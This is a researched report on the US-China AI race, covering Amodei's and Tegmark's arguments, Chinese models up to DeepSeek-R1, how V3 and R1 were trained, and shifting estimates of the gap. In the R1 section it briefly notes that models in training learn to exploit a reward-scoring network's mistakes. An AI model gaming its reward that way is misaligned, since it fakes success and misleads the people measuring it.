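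Amodei's stated reason for wanting a lead had changed, however. In 2023 he wanted the United States to have a lead so that it could slow down and test its models. In the entente strategy, the coalition gains a lead partly by scaling quickly, and the lead gives it military strength and bargaining power. The essay's subject explains some of the difference. Amodei later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had been trying to describe a civilization "where the risks had been addressed". Anthropic still believed in restraint, and at about the same time it published a revised Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for when stronger models need stronger safeguards.

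### Whether anyone could win such a race safely

Max Tegmark, whose MIT research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, attacked the strategy the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He distinguished an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thought the race to AGI was a suicide race because people were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He expected that if the West pursued the entente strategy, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners on safety to win. AGI would then arrive before anyone could control it, so it wouldn't matter which country had built it.

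Tegmark wanted countries to build what he called tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. A developer would have to show in numbers that its AGI was safe enough before putting it on the market, much as a jet engine maker has to quantify its engine's failure rate. Tegmark expected that once the United States and China both had such standards, they would share an interest in making other countries adopt them.

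Tegmark's case depends most on the claim that nobody will learn to control AGI in time. Someone who expects researchers to be able to build and test AGI in a sealed laboratory has much less reason to call the race suicidal. Tegmark acknowledged that Amodei took the danger of losing control seriously, and that they disagreed mainly because Amodei expected to avoid it. Amodei had justified this expectation to the Senate by saying that the best safeguards against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is in a good position to find them. Tegmark responded to this kind of optimism by challenging anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan for controlling AGI.

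One commenter on Tegmark's post thought the disagreement was about which outcome to fear more, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei thought permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, was much more likely than loss of control. A person with those beliefs could accept much of Tegmark's argument and still prefer to race. Another commenter objected that the winning move was to reach an agreement, which is different from refusing to race, and that treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate had gone badly.

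Amodei's 2023 testimony contains a better reply than his essay does. Competitors cut corners when they are close together, so if chip controls kept China far enough behind, the leader could stop to test its systems, and the race would be less dangerous than Tegmark supposed. But this only works if the leader does stop, and a coalition that scales quickly to win a possibly temporary advantage has little time to do so. Amodei was imagining a world in which the risks had been dealt with, but that doesn't rescue the argument, because the entente strategy is a plan for getting to that world. Mowshowitz similarly objected that how people keep control of AI probably affects whether the result is democratic, so Amodei could not assume control and ask only who would win. He also asked how the strategy's targets would react when they learned about it.

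Both critics, Tegmark and Mowshowitz, thought the plan might provoke its targets. If Tegmark was right that an entente would push China into racing, some later Chinese progress would be a result of the call for a democratic lead, whereas the driver account puts the progress first. Neither gave evidence of Chinese officials responding this way.

### The op-ed with Pottinger

Amodei's last major statement before R1, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), was also his most direct about China. He wrote it with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The Wall Street Journal published it on January 6, 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office and less than two weeks after DeepSeek released V3.

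Amodei and Pottinger did not name DeepSeek or any other Chinese AI developer or model in the op-ed. They described one Chinese executive, the head of a leading AI firm, who had recently said that the embargo on high-end chips was his main obstacle. They didn't identify him or his company, so they may have meant DeepSeek. Even if they did, they were citing his remark as evidence that export controls worked, not as a sign of what Chinese developers had achieved.

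Nearly everything else Amodei and Pottinger wrote about China's technology concerned its weakness. They wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips, the best in China, were "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's leading chip. There was no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips outside China, which they said suggested that the country was struggling to meet its own needs. They also cited the head of ASML, the Dutch company and largest maker of chipmaking equipment, who had said that American restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in making high-end chips. They used these points to answer the objection that countries subject to American rules would buy from China instead.

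They came closest to citing Chinese progress when they discussed evasion of export controls. They said Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still import advanced American chips, which allowed China to train models on the best hardware and "catch up with U.S. competitors". They wanted the new administration to close this loophole by allowing data centers in such countries to get American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware and to keep the largest and most critical data centers in the United States and its closest partners.

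The phrase about catching up and the date, so soon after V3, could support the driver account. The date is suggestive because Amodei said later in January that Anthropic had taken notice of V3 when it came out. But he and Pottinger described how China could catch up and gave no example of a model that had done so. They may have written most of the article before V3 appeared. They may also have seen that a strong Chinese model would complicate their claim that the controls were working, a problem Amodei had to address publicly after R1.

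Comparing the op-ed with the testimony of eighteen months earlier shows what had changed.

| | July 2023 testimony | January 2025 op-ed |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Unnamed adversaries | China, and totalitarian governments generally |
| Evidence about the rival | None | China's inferior chips and its ways around export controls |
| Forecast | AI may be much better at science and engineering in two to three years | AI will likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027 |
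| Request on chips | Secure the supply chain | Restrict overseas data centers that might help China, and track hardware exports |
| Request on safety | Compulsory tests before release, even if they slow AI down | A government assessment of AI's threats to national security |

The testimony's case for controlling chips reappeared in more detail, as the reinforcement account predicts. The forecasts fit the explanation that Amodei became more insistent because powerful AI was near. In March 2023 Anthropic had estimated only that the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years was greater than 10 percent. By January 2025 Amodei and Pottinger expected to see "a country of geniuses contained in a data center" within about two years. They argued that AI gains would compound, so whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades.

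Neither explanation accounts for the disappearance of compulsory testing. Amodei and Pottinger's audience is a simpler explanation than the driver account. They were writing for an administration that had campaigned on building data centers faster and cutting the regulations in the way, and they told it that both would be welcome. The driver account could also explain the change, because Amodei argued in 2023 that a secure lead leaves room for strict standards. If he had come to think that China was close behind, he would have had a reason to ask for less. But he and Pottinger wrote that China would probably need "years if not decades" to catch up in chip quality and quantity, which on his earlier reasoning would have left ample room for testing.

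## Chinese models released from 2021 to January 2025

Amodei and Pottinger named no Chinese model when they wrote about China in January 2025, although there were about a dozen notable ones by then. Chinese developers had been announcing large language models for three and a half years. The early ones competed with OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and none came close to the best American systems until 2024. Most of the scores below come from the developers, who chose the tests and the models to compare theirs with.

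### Competing on size

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored institute, released Wu Dao 2.0, which could produce text and images from prompts in Chinese or English. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* describes it as the largest such model in the world at the time.

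Larger models usually perform better, so researchers often used size as a rough guide to ability. GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs* did so for several Chinese models larger than GPT-3. But the parameter counts weren't really comparable. Wu Dao 2.0 used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model runs on each piece of text, whereas all of GPT-3 runs. Tsinghua's article compares the two models' language abilities only by size, and its one test result against an OpenAI model is for image generation.

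The American technology press noticed Wu Dao 2.0 within days. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described it as seemingly able to do everything GPT-3 could and more, and someone posted the news on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers. VentureBeat treated the model as an example of what Jack Clark called "model diffusion", the spread of GPT-3-style systems to many companies and governments. It called Clark OpenAI's policy director, though he had already left to help found Anthropic. So Clark was following this spread in Anthropic's first year, although VentureBeat's other examples were Russian, French and South Korean.

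A year later, researchers at Tsinghua and its spin-off Zhipu.AI produced an open-weight model with 130 billion parameters, trained on roughly equal amounts of Chinese and English. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the model beat the two-year-old GPT-3 by 0.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 5 percent on a test of predicting missing words. The model was evidence of what a Chinese team could do with chips it could buy freely, because the training run used 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips and ended on July 3, 2022, less than two months before the US government first required a license to sell the A100 to China.

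### Ernie Bot and the first open-weight models

Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-4. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* calls it a flop. The launch consisted of pre-recorded demonstrations, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that the model was "not perfect" and said he was releasing it because the market demanded it. Testers then found that it refused politically sensitive questions or changed the topic. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would probably keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level.

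Ernie Bot probably shaped foreign opinion more than stronger work did because it was a public product from a famous company. Nearly two years after its release, Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) still credited Baidu with China's first large language model, although Wu Dao and GLM-130B came earlier.

Alibaba, the e-commerce company, introduced its first Qwen model that spring, initially only as a service. In August and September 2023 it released the weights of Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B. With about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, both were less than a tenth the size of GPT-3. They were useful to programmers who wanted to run a model on their own machines, and they competed with other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 2, rather than with GPT-4.

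Two larger open-weight models followed in November 2023. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi-34B, which reached the top of a ranking of open models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. DeepSeek, then only a few months old, released DeepSeek LLM 67B. Liang Wenfeng runs both DeepSeek and the hedge fund that backs it, High-Flyer, which manages about $8 billion according to ChinaFile. DeepSeek reported that its model beat the largest Llama 2 model and that the chat version beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5's successor, GPT-4, eight months earlier.

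Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, before any of these four open-weight models was released. Russell said at the same hearing that Chinese developers had mostly built "copycat systems", which fits what was public at the time.

### What a specialist could see in 2024

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Like Wu Dao 2.0, it was a mixture-of-experts model. It had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion of them at a time. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a technical paper on later DeepSeek models, ranks it as the strongest open-weight mixture-of-experts model when it came out. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B followed in June and took first place on Hugging Face's open-model leaderboard.

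These rankings covered only models whose weights were public. Scores from a single tester help show how far the leading Chinese models were from the best closed American ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) later listed DeepSeek's own test scores for several Chinese and American models. The selection below gives scores, in percentages, for two DeepSeek models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B of September 2024, and two American rivals.

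| Test | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B (Sept. 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (Dec. 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.2 | 85.3 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 35.3 | 49.0 | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 56.3 | 80.0 | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 (high-school competition mathematics) | 4.6 | 23.3 | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
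| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | not given | 23.8 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 9.0 | 9.1 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

DeepSeek-V2 trailed GPT-4o on every test in the table, by 9 points on general knowledge and by 18 on MATH-500. In the summer of 2024, a specialist would have considered it a very good open-weight model, but not a frontier model.

Four months later, Qwen2.5-72B was ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics and within 2 points of it on general knowledge and science. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) judged it "arguably world-class" because it exceeded GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of tests. DeepSeek's figures support this judgment only for some skills, since Qwen2.5 was far behind both American models at repairing software and recalling facts. It also had far fewer total parameters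 than DeepSeek's models, which made it cheaper for others to run but may have limited how many facts it could store.

On November 20, 2024, DeepSeek put a reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, online and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview on mathematics problems. OpenAI had released o1-preview ten weeks earlier. Alibaba's Qwen team released its own reasoning model, the open-weight QwQ-32B-Preview, the following week. These previews are the earliest public evidence that Chinese developers could quickly reproduce the newest American technique.

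### How DeepSeek-V3 works

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, though Epoch AI dates it to December 24. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about one in 18, for each token (a word or piece of a word) because of how it divides up its work.

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the whole of a large network in each layer. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses among them:

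1. The model represents the token as a long list of numbers.
2. The router compares that list with a stored profile of each of 256 experts and gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
3. The model runs the eight experts with the highest scores, as well as a shared part that processes every token.
4. It adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

Routers tend to send more tokens to some experts than to others. If most tokens go to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the model's training goal, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router selects. After every training step, it lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. In a trial on a model with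 229 billion parameters, this method raised the score on one coding test from 40 to 46 percent but lowered the MMLU score by about a point.

DeepSeek-V3 also compresses the record it keeps of earlier text, which reduces the memory it needs while answering. To speed up training, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual kind but faster to process, and wrote software that let chips compute while they exchanged data.

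Much of this was already public. In V2, DeepSeek had used the compression method, its version of mixture-of-experts, and the reinforcement learning method that later produced R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture-of-experts in language models back to Google's GShard in 2020 and concludes that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough", though it notes that this is easier to see in hindsight. A reader of DeepSeek's papers in May 2024 could have known most of the methods, but not how well they would work in a model almost three times the size.

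In the table above, V3 beat the May version of GPT-4o on five of the six tests, though OpenAI had updated GPT-4o since. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to beat because Anthropic had updated it only two months before, and it remained ahead of V3 on science, software repairs and recall of facts. DeepSeek's claim that V3 was comparable to the leading closed models is fair for models that answer without lengthy reasoning, but OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length, was already better at hard mathematics.

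### What the $5.6 million left out

The most famous number about DeepSeek is the $5.576 million cost of training V3, which the company calculated in its technical report by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final stage took 5,000.

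DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. A company cannot know in advance which design will work, so some of that spending was necessary for the final run. The calculation also omits salaries, and because it uses a rental price for chips, it doesn't show what DeepSeek or High-Flyer spent on buying them.

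In V3's final stage, DeepSeek trained it partly on answers from an internal version of R1, so that V3 would pick up some of R1's habits of checking its own work. The 5,000 hours listed for that stage very likely also omit the training of R1, because DeepSeek later put the R1 project at 147,000 hours.

Many people compared the figure with American budgets that covered far more. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, put it at 3 to 5 percent of the reported cost of developing o1. That compares one training run with a whole development program, and V3 with a reasoning model that did a different job. Dawn reported that DeepSeek claimed to have spent only $5.6 million "developing the model", but DeepSeek had not claimed this. The figure for the training run may well be accurate, since V3 uses only a small share of its parameters on each token, but it was not an estimate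 of what a rival would have to spend to reach the same point.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and described how it was trained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whereas OpenAI had not published its method for o1. DeepSeek's researchers started with V3's base model, which had learned from text but had not been trained as an assistant, and tested whether it could learn to reason without human examples of reasoning. They called the resulting model R1-Zero.

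They gave the model problems with answers that a computer could check, such as mathematics questions with a definite result and programming tasks with test cases. For each problem it wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for placing its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. The researchers then calculated how each attempt compared with the others in its group:

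advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one step. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than the others and the model has nothing to learn from the group, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

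The older standard method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. Comparing attempts within a group makes that model unnecessary. The researchers also avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning, since models in training learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start, although nobody had instructed it to reconsider its work. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made R1 in several stages. It trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and used the result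 to generate about 600,000 correct worked solutions. It then trained the model on those solutions and 200,000 other examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek published these results for R1 and o1. The first five rows are percentages.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 (Dec. 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
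| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |

R1 and o1 were about equal in mathematics and programming contests, but o1 was better at science and far better at recalling facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two companies may have run the tests differently. On January 24, 2025, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, an independent site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That ranking corrected for the effect of length and formatting on votes.

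R1 equaled o1 but not OpenAI's best model, o3, a considerably stronger reasoning model announced in December. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and was little better than V3 at software engineering.

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a license that lets anyone use them. It also used R1's solutions to train six smaller models, four based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama, so developers with modest hardware could use some of R1's ability. Singer notes that another Chinese company, the Alibaba-backed start-up Moonshot, also released a reasoning model that competed with o1.

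It is less clear how much R1 drew on American models. In a later revision of the R1 paper, DeepSeek wrote that some of the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. It denied deliberately adding such material in the last phase of that training. The same revision put the cost of training R1 on top of V3 at about $294,000, a figure that was not available outside DeepSeek in January 2025.

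### The market fall of January 27

US stock markets did not react strongly to V3 in December or to R1 on the day of its release. The large fall came on Monday, January 27, when Nvidia's shares closed nearly 17 percent down, taking $589 billion off its market value, according to Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025). NBC DFW reported that this was the largest one-day loss any US company had suffered. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 3 percent, while the Dow Jones index rose.

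By mid-afternoon, McKenna reported, the chipmaker Broadcom had also fallen by more than 19 percent and Oracle, an investor in OpenAI's newly announced $500 billion Stargate data-center project, by roughly 15 percent. The power companies Constellation Energy and Vistra lost 20 percent and more than a quarter, respectively. Neither builds AI models, but both had gained from the expectation that AI would need enormous amounts of electricity. If good models could be trained cheaply, the industry might need fewer chips and power plants. The fall therefore largely reflected what investors thought about the cost of AI, and it is weaker evidence that they thought China was about to overtake the United States.

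People disagreed at the time about how important DeepSeek's success was. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, thought DeepSeek had some impressive innovations but could not replicate the large American companies' infrastructure, and he recommended buying the shares that had fallen.

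The timing is odd if markets were responding to new information. DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier and R1's test results a week earlier. The app that alarmed people, which Dawn described as running on V3, had been out since January 10, though it became the top free app in Apple's US store on January 27. The main change in the week after R1's release was that more people were paying attention to DeepSeek. Its score on Google Trends, which measures interest in a search term on a scale up to 100, rose from 2 to 100 over that week, according to Economy Middle East.

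### Who had noticed before the public

Specialists had been paying attention to Chinese models for longer. According to ChinaFile, V3 caused a stir in American technology circles when it appeared because it performed almost as well as the top US models. Even earlier, in November 2024, Clark wrote as Anthropic's head of policy that Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, was by some measures "world class" and possibly the best open-weight model anywhere. Singer quoted the remark the day after the market fell.

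Clark's remark makes clear that Anthropic's leadership knew of strong Chinese models. Amodei and Pottinger named none in the op-ed they published about seven weeks later, but that omission doesn't show that Chinese progress had no influence on them, only that they chose to argue from other evidence. Anyone who read the V3 report carefully in late December would also have learned that DeepSeek had an internal reasoning model called R1, so its release in January should have surprised the labs less than it surprised the public.

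Altman's public position hardened in the eleven weeks between his Brookings webinar on May 7, 2024, and his op-ed on July 25. DeepSeek-V2 came out at almost exactly the start of that period and Qwen2-72B about a month later, as Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models. This timing is the best support in the record for the view that Chinese progress drove OpenAI's call for a democratic lead. But both models were weaker than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May, and Altman wrote in the op-ed that the United States was ahead. If Chinese progress did drive the call, he would have had to be alarmed by its direction or by Chinese developers' success in open-weight models, and he mentioned neither.

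## How large the gap was thought to be at the time

DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B could have alarmed Altman in the summer of 2024 only if he thought they brought China close to the American frontier. The best-known estimates from that spring put China about two years behind. But experts had disagreed widely in 2023, and between September and December 2024 several prominent people cut their estimates to a few months or less.

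### Months or years in 2023

In April 2023 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao of Columbia University published *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, the first detailed English-language study of China's large models. It examined 26 models released from 2020 to 2022 and drew on interviews with researchers at leading Chinese laboratories. Ding and Xiao (2023) judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones, based on the models' size and scores on Western tests. One Baidu model, for example, had set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks.

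The evidence on computing power was mixed. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, trained its Yuan 1.0 model with about 12 percent more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3. But Huawei stopped training a model larger than GPT-3 after using only about a fifth of GPT-3's computing power, and Alibaba cut one training run from a planned 120 days to 35. Only three of the 26 teams reported training without Nvidia chips.

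Two months later, the same two researchers and Helen Toner of CSET wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article, that China trailed by "years, not months" (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). They relied on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The difference in timing helps reconcile this with Ding and Xiao's April judgment, which described models from before 2023, many of which competed with GPT-3. By June, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Baidu had answered with Ernie Bot, which users found struggled with simple mathematics.

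The Foreign Affairs article also compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, because they depended heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad. It argued that if American companies slowed down, the Chinese ones probably would too. On this view, even a short lag wouldn't mean that China was about to overtake the United States.

Toner, Xiao and Ding stressed how far behind China was to help persuade Congress to regulate AI. They thought fear of China was getting in the way. Ding was already arguing that people exaggerated China's abilities when Vanian (2019) profiled his work in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*.

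Toner and her colleagues were answering Altman, among others. He named no rival in his written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, but at the hearing he said that "a peril" of regulation was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". This brought him close to step 2 of the scale fourteen months before his op-ed, and helps explain why his argument in 2024 struck some observers as familiar. But he was warning about a side effect of regulation he was asking for, which is weaker than claiming that democracies must stay ahead. In the passage that Toner and her colleagues quote, he mentions no Chinese model.

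In an April 2023 interview with Nikkei Asia, relayed by ThePrint, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, named three organizations at "the absolute forefront": OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had released Wu Dao 2.0. He said the order could change within a year, but the gap was "almost always measured in months, not years". GZERO Media's *Can the US stay ahead of China on AI?* describes a similar answer he gave at the Munich Security Conference, where he added Baidu to the list of close competitors and saw no reason to assume that either country would keep a lasting lead.

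Smith cited no test results in either account, and the academy was a questionable choice for the top three. Ding and Xiao thought the academy's Wu Dao 2.0 had been "overhyped". They found it was a series of separate models, and that no paper clearly described the version with 1.75 trillion parameters. The academy also had a plagiarism scandal in 2022 over a long review of research on large models.

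Smith had reasons to describe the race as close. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and in the same interview he argued against stopping innovation to deal with AI's dangers, a position that is easier to defend if a rival is only months away. The Dispatch's *Microsoft Issues Warning About Chinese AI That Microsoft Helped Create* called his warning hypocritical. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing had helped develop NÜWA, an image and video generator that was one of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's survey. That history may also have given Smith a better view of Chinese research than most American executives had.

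### About two years in the spring of 2024

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, spoke about the gap so often that his estimates can be followed over time. He had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". He later set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on the US rivalry with China. He had also invested in Anthropic.

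In October 2023 Schmidt described China as "a couple years behind", according to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). He thought Chinese developers lacked Chinese-language training data and that export controls had kept them from getting the best chips, but he still predicted that China was "going to win". Someone can therefore be alarmed about China while believing it is well behind, so Altman needn't have thought the gap was small when he called for a democratic lead in his mid-2024 op-ed.

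Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said in a podcast published on April 3, 2024 that China's technology companies were "possibly two years behind" the top American ones, as quoted in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'* (Le, 2024). The headline omits "possibly". Tsai referred to OpenAI's leap ahead of the rest of the industry and said that American chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Alibaba.

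Tsai's estimate is more credible because a chairman has little to gain from calling his own company's field backward. But he also had a reason to emphasize the harm done by the chip restrictions, since Alibaba had cited the same restrictions five months earlier when it cancelled plans to spin off its cloud business. His host, Nicolai Tangen, was unlikely to be hostile, because he runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned almost 2 percent of Alibaba according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024).

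Schmidt gave his next estimate to Bloomberg on May 7, 2024, the day of Altman's Brookings webinar. He said the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", which "in my world is an eternity". Barinka, Hyde and Alba (2024), in *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*, also report his view that China was short of semiconductors but ready to win if it could get them. Schmidt had spent years urging Washington to take Chinese competition more seriously, so a comfortable lead did not help his case. His estimate and Tsai's carry some weight because they agreed despite the two men's very different interests.

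### The change in the autumn

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI and a former head of Google China, was among the first prominent figures to give a much lower estimate. In September 2024 he told a private equity conference that the best Chinese language models were six to nine months behind their American counterparts, and that less advanced Chinese models might be about 15 months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*.

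On October 16, Lee gave a more precise figure while launching 01.AI's new model, Yi-Lightning. It had just overtaken the May version of GPT-4o in Chatbot Arena's ranking by user votes, so he put his company five months behind OpenAI. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) applied this figure to the two countries, though Lee had calculated it only for 01.AI's position on Chatbot Arena.

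Lee was selling a model, and votes reward answers people like, which are not always the most capable ones. His forecast was less promotional. He said 01.AI trained on 2,000 chips while its competitors used 100,000, so he didn't expect to narrow the gap further. He thought staying about six months behind would be a good result.

Schmidt changed his mind in November. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reported that he told an audience at Harvard on November 18 that the United States was falling behind China. He gave four reasons: China had more electric power, its government subsidized AI companies, its firms had built powerful chips of their own, and they seemed to have assembled enough chips "to pull it off". He did not include test scores among his reasons. He said that restricting hardware had "worked for a while".

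In a Bloomberg interview about his new book, which came out that month, Schmidt was less sweeping but more specific. He said he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, and added, "I'm now wrong." According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he changed his mind because of models released in the previous couple of weeks. He named Qwen and a model transcribed as "Hongyong", evidently Tencent's Hunyuan, and thought they had caught up with the best American models or were very close behind. In mid-December he told ABC News much the same thing (*Chinese AI technology has caught up at a ‘remarkable’ speed*, 2024). Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* reports that he said the change had happened within the past six months.

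Schmidt's estimate of the gap fell from "two or three years" in May to roughly zero in November, little more than six months later. The actual gap is unlikely to have shrunk that fast. In DeepSeek's own comparison, Qwen2.5-72B was well behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at repairing software and recalling facts. Either Schmidt's May estimate was too high, his November estimates were too low, or both.

Even so, his assessment clearly changed because of particular Chinese models, as the driver account requires, but his recommendations came first. The commission he chaired had called in 2021 for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and much more military spending on AI, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

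### Why people looking at the same models disagreed

Part of the disagreement came from which models people compared. Lee gave two figures for China's lag on the same day, six to nine months and about 15 months. In a passage of a written Senate statement that was not about China, Schmidt put the lag between mid-tier and frontier models at about eighteen months to two years. By that estimate, a typical model from any country would have looked up to two years behind the best one, so comparing an ordinary Chinese model with GPT-4 would have shown a gap of that size even if China and the United States had been equal.

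The date of the comparison matters because Lee defined lag as the time his company had taken to match an old OpenAI model, which leaves out anything OpenAI had built since. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September, a month before Yi-Lightning appeared, and Lee said that many companies in both countries were now racing in o1's direction. The lag behind o1 could not yet be measured by his method.

Developers also had unreleased models. OpenAI's staff knew about their own but not about DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek had a working version of R1 before it published V3. Staff at an American lab could therefore have thought the gap was wider than outsiders did, and been partly wrong.

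Estimates of the gap differed most according to whether they were based on results or on computing power. Jack Clark's figures for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large allow a comparison. In the November 2024 newsletter *Import AI 391*, Clark (2024) estimated that Tencent had used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ calculations to train the model, while many Western frontier models had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, roughly ten times as many. At the growth rates Amodei had given the Senate in 2023 for the number and speed of chips, computing power increased about 3- to 10-fold a year. A tenfold shortfall therefore amounted to a lag of between one year and a little over two.

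However, Hunyuan-Large scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Meta had released that model in July, so by that measure Tencent was less than four months behind the best American open-weight model. Estimates of the gap based on the same paper could therefore differ by almost two years, depending on whether they used test scores or chips.

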